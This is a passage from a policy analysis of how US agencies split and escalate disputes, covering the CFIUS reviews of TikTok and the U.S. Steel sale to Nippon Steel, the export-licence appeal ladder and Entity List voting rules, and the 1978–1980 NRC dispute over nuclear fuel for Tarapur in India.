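Heifetz and Grotto blame fear of criticism more than bargaining among agencies. They also describe how burdens can grow after an agreement is signed. Many agreements require the company to hire an outside monitor or auditor, and the company generally needs CFIUS's approval to hire a new one. A company that finds its auditor overzealous must explain to CFIUS, which does not pay the bill, why it wants a change. Auditors can then expand their own work with little risk of losing the client. A single agency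 could create the same problem with the same clause.

Their main remedy is to make deputy secretaries accountable for conditions. CFIUS could propose conditions only if the deputy secretary of each lead agency certified in writing that they were necessary and narrowly tailored to the risk. Agreements would also expire after five years unless deputy secretaries renewed them on the same grounds.

Certification would make named officials responsible for decisions that a committee now makes, and staff might drop a marginal clause rather than ask a deputy secretary to defend it. But if officials impose conditions because they fear political criticism, certification would give the decision to people who are more exposed to that criticism. A deputy secretary who expects a hostile congressional hearing might sign anything that looked protective. The rule would also require a special signature to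 impose conditions but not to omit them, so it favours clearance. That would suit the clients of Heifetz, who practises before the committee. Grotto is a former National Security Council official, but the paper relies on consultations with dozens of lawyers, most of whom presumably have similar clients. This doesn't make their account wrong, but the evidence that conditions are useless comes mainly from the side that has to comply with them, and the agreements themselves are secret.

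### TikTok and the use of delay

The committee's longest public negotiation ended without an agreement. In 2017 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, bought Musical.ly, a Shanghai-based app with many American users, without first getting CFIUS clearance. The committee began looking into the purchase two years later. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance sued, and the Biden administration put the case on hold while it negotiated over safeguards, chiefly a plan to store Americans' data with the American company Oracle and let outsiders inspect the app's code.

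ByteDance submitted a detailed draft agreement in August 2022. The government did not sign it, and by March 2023 officials were again asking for a sale. In April 2024, Congress passed a law that required a sale or a ban. Trump, back in office, repeatedly postponed enforcement, and a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American business in January 2026.

TikTok kept operating under ByteDance throughout the negotiation. The president had already issued an order, so the usual 90-day deadline no longer applied, and the lawsuit was on hold. The delay gave ByteDance most of what it wanted, much as delay had let Tencent keep its shares in game companies. It also let officials avoid both approving a Chinese-owned app and enforcing a ban on one that much of the country used.

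The TikTok case clearly involved stalling, but it is a less clear example of deadlock between agencies than the Tencent dispute. The negotiators faced a real technical question about whether anyone could reliably check such a large and changing body of software. A single department might have spent just as long on it and been just as reluctant to announce the answer.

### U.S. Steel: the president speaks first

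Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023 for $14.9 billion. The sale was politically sensitive in an election year. Linklaters' *Threading the Needle Between National Security and Politics* points out that U.S. Steel employed 4,000 people in Pennsylvania, a state that both parties thought they could win. Politicians reacted before CFIUS could have finished its analysis. Chou and Sracic, who favour the deal, recall that President Biden's economic adviser Lael Brainard asked for "serious scrutiny" of the deal's effects on security and supply chains. Both Pennsylvania senators wanted the company to stay in American hands.

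Biden came out against the sale in March 2024. Trump, then campaigning for president, also promised to block it. The United Steelworkers union doubted that Nippon Steel would keep jobs at unionised plants, honour the benefits the union had negotiated or protect American production from cheap imports.

Nippon Steel responded by promising to invest $2.7 billion in unionised plants, not to import steel slabs that would compete with American blast furnaces, and not to lay off workers or close plants during the basic labour agreement (Boak, Levy and Khalil, 2024, *Biden will decide whether US Steel can be sold*). It also offered each U.S. Steel employee a $5,000 bonus. Some local officials and union members came to support the deal.

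### How the committee divided

The agencies reportedly did not split along security and economic lines. Bernard (2024), in the steel trade column *Final Thoughts*, summarises a Financial Times report that Defense, the Treasury and State saw no security risk. The Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, opposed the deal, and one source said that Commerce and Energy had "reservations". According to Linklaters' *Biden Blocks Nippon Steel-US Steel* (2025), later press reports said that Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm also opposed it and that the Justice Department did not share the opponents' objections. These accounts rely on anonymous officials and omit two voting members, Homeland Security and the White House science office, so nobody can say whether a majority wanted the deal in December 2024.

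The committee's debate was about steel production. The committee warned the companies in a letter that a takeover could reduce American output and so create a security risk, according to a Washington Post report relayed by VOA. Nippon Steel offered to put American citizens in top management and on U.S. Steel's board, but committee members disagreed about whether such remedies would be enough.

The companies sent the committee three draft mitigation agreements in the autumn. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nippon, US Steel file suit after Biden administration blocks $15 billion deal* (2025), they later alleged that someone had told CFIUS to make no counterproposals and hold no discussions with them. The Japan Times (2025) reported that they also claimed there was "virtually no substantive engagement" and called the review a sham. But the committee's mid-December letter listed four in-person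 meetings and three phone calls since early September. Both accounts could be true, because officials can hold meetings without negotiating.

In mid-December the Treasury warned the companies that the nine agencies were struggling to agree, according to a Financial Times story that Air Freight News relayed. On December 23, the last day for a decision, the committee referred the deal to the president. U.S. Steel's *U. S. Steel Statement on CFIUS Referring Decision on Pending Transaction* (2024) confirms that the members could not reach consensus.

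A week later the companies made a fourth offer, a ten-year government veto over cuts to U.S. Steel's production capacity. This offer came closest to addressing the committee's stated concern. Linklaters thought the time limit reduced its value, since the concern was the long-term survival of an industry. By then the committee had also finished its work, and only Biden could accept the offer.

The bargaining model suggests that agencies which agree about what the president will do should settle among themselves. In the U.S. Steel case, everyone knew what Biden wanted, but the agencies still did not settle. The model explains why the Trade Representative had no reason to accept conditions, since the president had already promised something stronger. The Treasury and Defense could have saved trouble by joining a recommendation to block, but they would have had to endorse a risk analysis they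 reportedly did not believe. By disagreeing, they could leave that judgement to the president. This simple model does not account for an official's reluctance to endorse a finding that seems false.

That reluctance also reflects well on the committee. Several of its most important members reportedly declined to endorse the president's position, even though he had announced it nine months earlier and could dismiss any of them.

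### Biden's order: supply chains or votes?

Biden blocked the sale on January 3, 2025. Cleary Gottlieb's *President Biden Issues Order Blocking the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel* (2025) explains that the order cited "credible evidence" that Nippon Steel might act in a way that threatened national security, and found that other laws gave inadequate protection. The statute requires both findings. In an accompanying statement, quoted in Thompson Hine's *Biden Blocks the Proposed Sale of U.S. Steel to Japanese-Based Nippon Steel* (2025), Biden said that a "domestically owned and operated steel industry" was a security priority and essential to resilient supply chains.

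The supply-chain argument against the deal is worth taking seriously. The law directs presidents to consider whether domestic industry can meet defence needs and how foreign control affects that capacity. In 2022 Biden ordered CFIUS to look at supply chains well beyond military contracts. Nippon Steel has mills in several countries, and in a long slump it might close American furnaces before Japanese ones. It might also discourage U.S. Steel from asking for tariffs on imported steel. The Trade Representative understands that danger better than the Pentagon does, so the office's opposition was not in itself suspicious.

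The argument is much weaker as a case for a ban. Linklaters notes that the order did not explain how or why Nippon Steel would do harm, although the company already had factories in six American states and came from an allied country. U.S. Steel appeared to have no direct government supply contracts. Freshfields' *Nippon Steel's Bid for U.S. Steel Blocked under National Security Law* (2025) goes further and argues that Nippon Steel's binding promises would have protected American production better than any alternative. An American owner could have closed the same furnaces without anyone's permission. A president worried about capacity had reason to demand strong conditions, and Nippon Steel's offer addressed capacity directly.

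Freshfields also calls this the first time a president had formally blocked an investment that was not Chinese. That overlooks Broadcom, which was based in Singapore when Trump stopped its bid for the American chipmaker Qualcomm in 2018, though the worry in that case was also about China. Freshfields notes that agencies with security expertise had asked for every earlier block, whereas the Trade Representative's office reportedly led the push for this one and Defense did not support it. Heifetz and Grotto recall that the Trade Representative used to be one of the members that argued for open investment.

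The case for an electoral motive rests mainly on timing. Biden took a position in March 2024, long before the committee had finished its analysis, and it matched the wishes of a union whose support he was seeking. The companies argued in their brief that this announcement corrupted everything that followed. But Biden signed the order two months after the election, and he had dropped out of the race long before. Linklaters thinks this only partly rebuts the claim of an electoral motive, since other Pennsylvania politicians who had backed Biden's position still had elections to face. A president may also keep a promise he made to win votes after he no longer needs them.

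Biden may have sincerely believed that steel should stay in American hands for security reasons and also known that this belief was popular in Pennsylvania. There is stronger evidence that the decision did not depend on the committee's work. Biden had reached a conclusion before the members could compare the risk with the proposed remedies, and the final statement did not explain why those remedies would fail.

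U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel sued in the federal appeals court in Washington. Their *Petition for Review* (2025) names Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, the committee's chair, among the respondents, although the Treasury reportedly saw no security risk in the deal. The U.S. Code bars courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a deal or the findings behind it. But in 2014 the same court had allowed a company to argue that CFIUS had denied it a fair process, so the challenge focused on the committee's conduct. If it had succeeded, the likely remedy was another review.

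### A second split and the opposite result

Trump gave the companies their new review instead. It began in April 2025, and by late May the committee had split again. *National security panel split on risks of U.S. Steel deal — again* (Troy, 2025) quotes a White House official as saying that the agencies were not unanimous but most believed conditions could probably deal with any risks.

Trump was still promising in December to block the sale, but in June he allowed it. The companies had to sign a mitigation agreement and give the government a "golden share", a single share that carries a veto over certain corporate decisions. The president, or an official he chooses, can stop U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, cutting promised investment or transferring production and jobs abroad. Nippon Steel also promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028, several times its earlier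 pledge to the unionised plants.

The golden share is a poor example of a lowest-common-denominator decision, although it looks like a middle course between a ban and simple approval. It is one of the most intrusive conditions any government has attached to an American takeover, and no account suggests that the agencies chose it because it was the most they could all tolerate. It resembles the capacity veto the companies had offered Biden on December 30, but it has wider powers and no ten-year limit. The blocked and approved deals were therefore more alike than the two presidents' opposite decisions suggest.

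The two rounds were close to a natural experiment because the law, the buyer and the target stayed the same while the president changed. The result also changed, as the theory of escalation predicts. But new cabinet members had replaced those who sat in 2024, and Nippon Steel was offering more. The committee may have moved from a split to a favourable majority partly because the terms were better and partly because its new members could see that the president was open to a deal. The published accounts don't show how much each factor contributed.

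Global Competition Review's *Nippon Steel/US Steel approval raises questions over politics, precedent and process* quotes Jonathan Gafni, a former CFIUS official, who saw political interference in both the order and its apparent reversal. Another commentator in the article compared the outcome with the TikTok litigation. In both cases, companies challenged a doubtful decision and the government stepped back before a court could set clearer limits on the committee's powers. As a result, no court ruled on the allegation that CFIUS had been told not to negotiate.

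According to S&P Global's *Experts warn Biden's blocking of US Steel-Nippon Deal potentially damaging* (2025), Biden could reject the merger only because CFIUS had failed to agree. This is nearly right as a matter of law. If all the members had certified in December 2024 that no concern remained, the deal would have had lasting protection. But a president who wants to decide a case can usually do so. The committee may refer a deal simply by asking for a decision. Its voting members also serve at the president's pleasure, and one loyal member can prevent clearance by refusing to agree.

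The split did not favour either blocking or approving the sale. If the members had agreed on conditions in December 2024, Biden would have had no case to decide, and if they had united behind a ban, Trump would have found it more awkward to approve the sale five months later. Because they divided both times, each president could point to departments that shared his view. No court could review the choice to block. Linklaters had suggested in January 2025 that Trump might use approval as a bargaining chip with Japan over tariffs or defence spending, and the committee's divided advice would not have prevented that.

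## How are disputes over export licences escalated, and who prevails?

The split over U.S. Steel went to the president, but disputes over export licences almost never do. One Commerce Department official can settle them, and an agency that disagrees has to appeal. President Clinton's *Executive Order 12981* (1995) set up the present system, with a deadline for each stage of a dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the regulation now in force, keeps the same stages and deadlines.

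### One disputed licence

Suppose an American company applies to sell precision measuring machines to a factory in China, and the Defense Department suspects that the factory makes missile parts. The Bureau has nine days after registering the application to check it and send it to Defense, State and Energy. The three departments then have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that wants a denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them. If a department misses the deadline, the Bureau can treat it as having no objection.

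If Defense recommends denial and Commerce wants to approve, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Officials from four departments discuss it, and the company applying for the licence can present information in person. The chair, a career Commerce employee, then decides alone.

If the chair approves the sale, Defense has five days to appeal. A Senate-confirmed official must make the appeal, so Defense staff first have to persuade a political appointee to take it up. Assistant secretaries from the same four departments vote on the appeal in the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. The next stage is the Export Administration Review Board, made up of the cabinet secretaries themselves. Only the head of a department can appeal to the board, or from the board to the president.

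| Stage | Who decides | Rule | Time allowed | Days used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | Bureau of Industry and Security | Approve, refer or announce a planned denial | 9 days | 9 |
| Agency review | Defense, State and Energy | Each recommends; silence means no objection | 30 days | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair | Decides alone in most cases | 14 days | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
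| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
| President | The president | Decides alone | 5 days to appeal, no limit on the decision | 90 |

The time limits add up to 90 days, which is also the overall limit for resolving an application or referring it to the president. Many delays don't count, including the time officials spend checking the foreign buyer or consulting other governments, and the time the company spends answering questions or considering proposed conditions. An application can therefore stay pending for much longer than 90 days without breaking the rule.

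Defense cannot block a licence by ignoring a case, because its silence counts as consent, but Commerce can, because the regulation does not grant a licence when the Bureau misses a deadline and the company may not ship without one.

An appeal also delays the export. If Defense appealed all the way to the president, it could hold up the machines for 37 days after the chair's decision, plus however long the president took to decide. A factory that needed the machines sooner might buy them from another country, which would give Defense a security veto in practice even if it lost every vote.

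### Why ties matter

The 1995 order gave votes to five agencies, but one of them, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, became part of the State Department in 1999. The remaining four can tie. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to June 2021, explains in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that a tie in the Advisory Committee leaves the Operating Committee chair's decision in place.

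If the chair has sided with Commerce, Defense needs the votes of both State and Energy to reverse the decision, while Commerce needs only one of them to protect it. If the chair had refused the licence, Defense would have the advantage, since Commerce would then need two allies. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the chair is neutral.

The chair had less power under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Interagency Committee Consultation on Export Controls* (1971). The chair could only make a recommendation, and one member's objection normally sent the case to the Advisory Committee. Since 1995, a case has gone further only if the losing agency appeals. Because that agency now bears the whole burden of escalation, its threat to escalate is less believable.

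### How many cases go up, and how long they take

Kim estimates that about 1% of applications have traditionally gone to the Operating Committee, and that agencies appeal 5% to 10% of its decisions. Cases rarely reach the cabinet-level board. In 2023 the Bureau processed 37,943 applications, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). At Kim's rates, about 380 would have gone to the Operating Committee, and agencies would have appealed between 19 and 38 of those to the Advisory Committee.

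The true numbers for that year may have been higher. Kim says the committees' caseload grew substantially after Commerce began requiring licences for simple technology going to two Chinese companies, the telecoms maker Huawei in 2019 and the chipmaker SMIC in 2020. The new rules did not make clear which sales to approve, so the agencies argued about what the policy was.

Neither Kim nor GAO says how often the higher bodies overturn the chair. By Kim's figures, agencies appeal against at most 10% of the chair's decisions, so at least 90% stand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* has a section on escalated applications, but Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported that the Bureau had yet to publish its reports for 2024 and 2025. The committees' discussions are secret, and a company learns the decision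 on its application but not which department objected or what it said.

Even a full count of escalations would overstate how often the agencies disagree. Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial only to start the dispute process, because the Bureau then shares more information. The Bureau writes reports on whether foreign buyers are reliable and keeps them on a classified website that few people in other departments can open. Energy officials said they do not always know that a report exists.

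Processing time depends heavily on the destination. *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2023), testimony to Congress by the assistant secretary then in charge of licensing, gives an average of about 90 days for applications for China in 2022, against 43 days for other countries. The agencies denied or returned about 26% of the 5,064 applications for China. Across all countries, the Bureau approved 85% in 2023, according to Transport Topics. These rates are a poor measure of how lenient officials are because, as Kendler pointed out, companies seldom apply for licences they expect the government to refuse.

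Waits have since become much longer, at least for the companies that answer surveys. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found that 56% of responding exporters had average reviews of more than 180 days, compared with an average of 38 days for all applications in 2023. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), 31% of companies had licences pending for one to two years, though most said comparable applications had taken one to three months. CSIS could not verify what companies reported. Companies with stuck applications may also be keener to answer such surveys, but that alone is unlikely to explain waits of a year or more.

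Transport Topics found that licensing officers had instructions to suspend all processing soon after the new administration took office in 2025, and that the pause lasted for months. A 43-day government shutdown followed later that year. Disagreement between agencies is therefore probably not the main cause of the delays.

The Bureau was already short of staff. According to GAO, applications rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, while the office that handles them had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Applications per position therefore rose from about 114 to about 174. An agency deciding alone would have had the same backlog, though its staff would have saved the time they now spend consulting three other departments.

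### Does Commerce override the security agencies?

In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023), the Republican chairman, Michael McCaul, concluded that the Bureau of Industry and Security "routinely ignores" important advice from the security and foreign policy agencies. He also thought the Bureau too often put business first because its parent department, Commerce, promotes exports.

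The best-known statistic behind this charge is a reported 60% increase in the Operating Committee's non-consensus decisions over fiscal years 2017 to 2019. The Congressional Record's *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process* (2024) shows Representative Rich McCormick citing that increase in the House, then saying that the Bureau had ignored everyone else's objections 60% of the time. The increase doesn't show how often the Bureau did so, because a rise from 50 divided decisions to 80 would be 60% whether the committee decided 100 cases or 1,000. Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach*, a law firm's summary of McCaul's report, also describes the figure as an increase.

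McCormick also said that in more than 10% of cases the chair appeared to take a position that only one other member supported. He did not say whether he meant 10% of all decisions or only of the divided ones, but either way the chair sometimes rules against most of the committee.

Kim replies that the vast majority of the chair's recent decisions followed unanimous recommendations. Kim also says that when the chair departed from Defense's advice, the facts did not support that advice or the advice did not meet the legal standard for a denial. Kim made many of these decisions, and so is not a neutral judge of them.

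Only cases on which the agencies disagree go to the committee, so if most of its votes are unanimous, as claimed, the agencies must usually have come to agree once the cases were there. One innocent explanation, based on GAO's finding, is that some agencies had objected only to see the file and dropped the objection after reading it. But an agency that expects to lose may also give way to avoid the trouble of an appeal, and the vote would be unanimous in either case.

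According to AJOT's *Key Republican slams lax enforcement of China tech trade curbs*, McCaul's report attributes the small number of appeals to the five-day limits. Five days is very little time to brief a Senate-confirmed official and find legal grounds for an appeal. It should be enough for a case that Defense considers dangerous, but the agency may leave many less serious cases unappealed.

The veto-player model predicted that disputes over exports would tend to end in refusal or delay. The delays fit this prediction, but critics complain that Commerce approves too much. The model can account for this because Defense has no formal veto over a licence. It can recommend a denial and appeal, but the chair's approval stands unless Defense persuades enough of the other agencies.

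A department that wins conditions on a licence in the Operating Committee may still lose them afterwards. Defense officials gave GAO seven examples of licences from which the Bureau had removed conditions after the committee agreed to them. The officials found the changes later while searching old licences for precedents. The Bureau acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven. It said the conditions removed from three of these licences repeated promises the exporter had already made, and those removed from the other two covered items or uses outside the application. If so, the removals did little harm, but the Bureau made them without asking the departments that wanted the conditions. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to consult them in future.

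### What a majority vote would change

Congress has already allowed the Operating Committee to decide cases on a few subjects by majority vote. Under the U.S. Code's *Review of interagency dispute resolution process* (2021), it "may" do so for the hottest parts of jet engines, commercial communication satellites, and emerging and foundational technology. McCormick complained that the chair typically rules without calling a vote.

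McCormick's *Export Dispute Resolution Act* (2026) would change "may" to "shall". It would also extend the rule to exports to Russia and to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, which include China. The chair would decide only if the members could not reach a majority. The House passed an earlier version in March 2024, but it did not become law. On April 22, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 to send the new bill to the full House (*Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). In June, McCormick proposed the same text as an amendment to a larger bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

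The bill would change less than either side suggests. Suppose Defense, State and Energy all oppose a sale to China that Commerce supports. At present the chair can approve it, but the three can reverse that decision in the Advisory Committee if one of them appeals. Under the bill they would win in the Operating Committee, and Commerce would have to appeal to a body where the same three departments have a majority. If only Defense and State opposed the sale, the vote would be 2–2 and the chair would decide, as now. The bill would not help Defense if it were the only department opposed.

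The change would mainly spare a majority the trouble of appealing. That matters if the five-day limit discourages appeals, but it matters very little if agencies already appeal whenever they care about the result.

Kim opposed a different amendment in 2021, arguing that it would let one agency's view dominate. That objection doesn't apply to a majority vote, but another of Kim's arguments does. Kim compares the chair to a judge who applies written rules to the facts, and says that an agency that dislikes the rules should try to change them instead of voting against them in one company's case. This is a good reason to let the chair decide when the rules are clear, but by Kim's own account they were not clear for Huawei and SMIC. A chair who decides such cases is making policy, and it is hard to see why a career official in one department should do that against the wishes of three others.

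### The blacklist has a different voting rule

Kendler told Congress that the Entity List, Commerce's blacklist of foreign companies, had more than 700 Chinese entries by December 2023. Officials often start from a presumption of refusal when an exporter applies for a licence to supply a listed company.

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add a company and a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry. Commerce chairs the committee but cannot decide alone. Any member can propose a change, and the committee must vote within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal unless all the members agree to wait.

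Different rules for adding and removing companies make the list more likely to grow than to shrink. Suppose a company no longer poses a danger, and each of four agencies independently has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing its removal. A unanimity rule would keep the company on the list 34% of the time, and a rule requiring three votes would keep it there 5% of the time. Unanimity is better at keeping dangerous companies on the list. If each agency independently has a 20% chance of wrongly agreeing to remove one, all four would agree in about 0.2% of cases, and at least three in about 2.7%.

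This trade-off may be sensible, because a listed company has a strong incentive to appear reformed, and a new name or new owners can make its past hard to trace. But a company that the committee listed by mistake bears most of the loss and cannot use the Bureau's ordinary appeal procedure.

However, the unanimity rule can be overridden on appeal. An agency that loses a vote on removal can take the matter to the Advisory Committee, which decides by majority, and the regulation expressly allows the higher bodies to change the list without unanimous agreement. One agency can therefore keep a company on the list by itself only if no other agency appeals. The effort of escalating is the main obstacle for an agency that wants a company removed, as it is for one that objects to a licence.

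Other agencies can outvote Commerce, but they rely on it to start and finish the process. The 30 days begin only when its official circulates a proposal, and the regulation sets no deadline for doing that. The Bureau also drafts the notice that puts a decision into effect.

### Letters that avoid the ladder

In an is-informed letter, Commerce tells one company that a specified export now needs a licence. The letter has the force of a new rule, but only for the company that receives it. A competitor selling the same product can keep exporting it as before unless it gets a letter too.

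Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau, told a House hearing in July 2026 that these letters do not need formal approval from State, Defense and Energy, according to S&P Global (2026). The Bureau can therefore choose whether to consult those agencies. In June 2026, Commerce used one of these letters to restrict access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The End-User Review Committee can also decide to inform a company individually instead of publishing a rule, but its members vote on that decision.

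With a letter, Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a company in a day, without a majority and without giving the other departments a chance to object. The company then needs the government's agreement to export, whereas previously it could export unless the government stopped it. If it applies for a licence, the other departments can review the application and appeal against the result, so the letter bypasses the escalation process only at the start.

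This speed is useful when a shipment is about to leave, but it also removes the check that joint review is supposed to provide. With a letter, Commerce can impose a security restriction that the Pentagon might consider pointless, although critics of the licensing system usually worry that Commerce will allow too much. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that private letters were replacing public rules that apply equally to everyone.

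### Why did additions to the blacklist stop?

The government added 465 parties to the Entity List in 2023, according to GAO. As of July 2026, it had added none since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, S&P Global reported, citing CSIS. Possible explanations include a deadlocked committee and a decision by the president or his senior officials.

Deadlock is unlikely because three of the four agencies can add a company over the fourth's objection. If the committee cannot reach a majority by its deadline, the proposal moves up to the next body, and it should reach the president within about ten weeks. A deadlock could delay a few difficult cases for that long, but it could not easily stop every addition for nine months unless the president also left the cases undecided, which would amount to a kind of policy.

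The timing suggests a link to trade talks with China. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. It suspended the rule for a year in November, soon after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea. The Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) later extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China extended its own suspension by the same two months on the same day, which China's commerce ministry said implemented what the two sides had agreed in trade talks. Both governments were evidently treating their blacklists as negotiable.

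The suspension covers affiliates, though, and does not stop the committee from adding new names. A truce with China also does not explain why the government added no names from other countries. Earlier additions included companies that supplied Russia or helped Iran's weapons programmes, and adding more such companies need not have upset the talks unless they were Chinese.

Part of the explanation may therefore lie inside Commerce. Curi and Caputo reported that White House and intelligence officials had pressed the department to act against Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer accused of diverting chips, which suggests that some people close to the president wanted additions and could not get them. Commerce controls when proposals circulate, so it could have held them back without losing a vote. Kessler told the House hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security",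 which fits a department that was in no hurry. The shutdown in late 2025 would explain at most a few weeks of the gap.

Presidential policy is still the more likely main cause. A president who wanted new names on the list could have told the commerce secretary to circulate them, and nine months is a long time to tolerate a secretary's reluctance. If Russian and Iranian companies were added but no Chinese ones, that would strengthen the case that the trade truce was the cause. Many additions after a change of leadership at Commerce would suggest that the department had been the obstacle.

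The Foreign Affairs Committee approved McCormick's bill and, on the same day, another to speed up decisions on the Entity List. Faster decisions would help if proposals were stuck at Commerce or between agencies, but they would make little difference if the president did not want new names on the list, because the last appeal goes to the president.

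## What do joint nuclear arrangements show about shared authority?

The president can also have the final say on nuclear exports, but sometimes must first publicly overrule an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, and the White House does not direct their votes. A dispute over reactor fuel for India tested this arrangement in 1978 and again in 1980.

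### Fuel for Tarapur

The United States had agreed to supply all the fuel for India's Tarapur power station, and India had agreed to use no other fuel there. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. It also kept several of its nuclear facilities closed to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

An application to ship more fuel reached the commission in early 1977, and the executive branch recommended approval. On April 20, 1978, the commissioners split 2–2. President Carter told Congress in *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India* (American Presidency Project) that the government had previously had "no clear way" to handle such a deadlock. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act had created a procedure for this only six weeks before the vote. Carter used it a week after the split, authorising the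 shipment of 7,638 kilograms of uranium in *Executive Order 12055* (1978).

Under *42 USC 2155*, as reproduced by OpenJurist, if the commission cannot make the findings it needs to issue an export licence, it must publish its reasons and any dissents, then send the application to the president. The president can authorise the export only after finding that a refusal would seriously harm American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons or otherwise endanger national security. The president must also explain to Congress why the export should go ahead despite the commission's decision. Congress then has 60 days in session to object.

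Carter argued in 1978 that a refusal would make it harder to persuade India to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all its civilian nuclear facilities. The new law made these safeguards a condition of American supply but allowed about two years for negotiation. The commission approved another shipment in 1979. Commissioner John Ahearne supported it because Indian Prime Minister Morarji Desai had turned away from nuclear explosions.

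By the spring of 1980, Indira Gandhi had replaced Desai and would not rule out further explosions, and India still refused full-scope safeguards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now had seven applications, two for fuel and five for spare parts. In its *Memorandum and Order* (1980), four commissioners refused to license any of them, and the fifth, who was absent, would have agreed.

The State Department thought the fuel applications were exempt from the safeguards rule because the exporter had filed them before September 10, 1979 and had expected to ship before the rule took effect in March 1980. The commissioners replied that Congress had meant the deadline to be a strict cutoff. On the State Department's reading, an application could escape the rule even if officials delayed it for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's general counsel added that the government seemed to have changed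 its position, since a State Department official had told Congress in 1978 that countries must accept full-scope safeguards within two years to keep receiving supplies.

The commissioners said they had found only that the applications did not meet the legal criteria, and that their refusal was not a recommendation for or against the exports. Carter (1980) quoted this point to Congress in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* when he authorised the shipments in June.

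Both sides cited the danger that India would extract plutonium from the 200 tons of American-supplied fuel it held from Tarapur, which could yield more than a ton. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky complained that India was holding the fuel hostage, and warned that other countries would ask for the same exception. Carter feared that if supplies stopped, India would say the United States had broken the agreement and would feel free to extract the plutonium. He also wanted closer ties with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The president could weigh such an argument, but the commission's legal criteria gave it little room to do so.

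In September the House voted 298–98 to reject the exports. The Senate let them through by 48–46 after Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to a New York Times story quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Time's *Carter Pulls One Out* adds that the foreign affairs committees of both chambers had also opposed him. Of the 490 legislators who voted on the floor, 344 opposed the exports, which went ahead because only an objection by both chambers could stop them. If the exports had needed approval from both chambers, the House alone could have stopped them. The default outcome mattered more than the number of opponents, as in the veto-player model.

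### What the commission's refusal achieved

Before the commissioners voted, the State Department had told them that Carter was prepared to authorise the fuel if they refused, so everyone knew how the dispute was likely to end. The bargaining model would predict a settlement in these circumstances. But the commissioners had a specific legal question to answer and, unlike members of CFIUS, were protected from dismissal by the president for giving an unwelcome answer.

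The refusal did not stop the exports, but it made Carter defend them in writing and fight for them in Congress during an election campaign. Voters and legislators could read both the commissioners' objections and his reply. In the U.S. Steel case, by contrast, the public learned of the agencies' disagreements mainly through leaks.

This check has since weakened. Carter doubted that Congress could constitutionally overturn his decision with a resolution he could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar power in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha*. Congress would now probably have to pass a law, and would need two-thirds of both chambers if the president vetoed it.

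It is harder to say whether Carter made the right decision. India never accepted full-scope safeguards, so the exports failed to achieve one of their main aims. A refusal might have failed too, and the United States might have lost its remaining controls over the fuel at Tarapur.

Critics also blamed the commission for delays. The older of the two fuel applications took almost three years, from November 1977 to the Senate vote in September 1980. Most of that time was spent waiting for the executive branch, which took almost 17 months to make its first recommendation. In August 1979 the commission asked how the changes in India's government affected the case, and the State Department did not answer for nearly nine months. The commission refused the licences nine days later. A prompt answer would have given the commissioners time to decide before the safeguards rule took effect.

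GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) found a similar pattern across all nuclear exports. Of the 121 applications that had been pending for more than 60 days in November 1980, the executive branch had 99 and the independent commission had 9, with the rest listed as special cases. The commission was therefore not the main source of delay, although the State Department pointed out that some of the 99 could not proceed because foreign governments had not given the required assurances.

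The legal deadlines are nevertheless stricter for the commission. If it has not acted within 120 days of a favourable recommendation, the president can take over the case, although public hearings or unanswered questions can extend this period. The executive branch has 60 days to make its recommendation, but the secretary of state can allow more time by deciding that this is in the national interest and notifying two congressional committees. By 1981 no president had taken over a late case.

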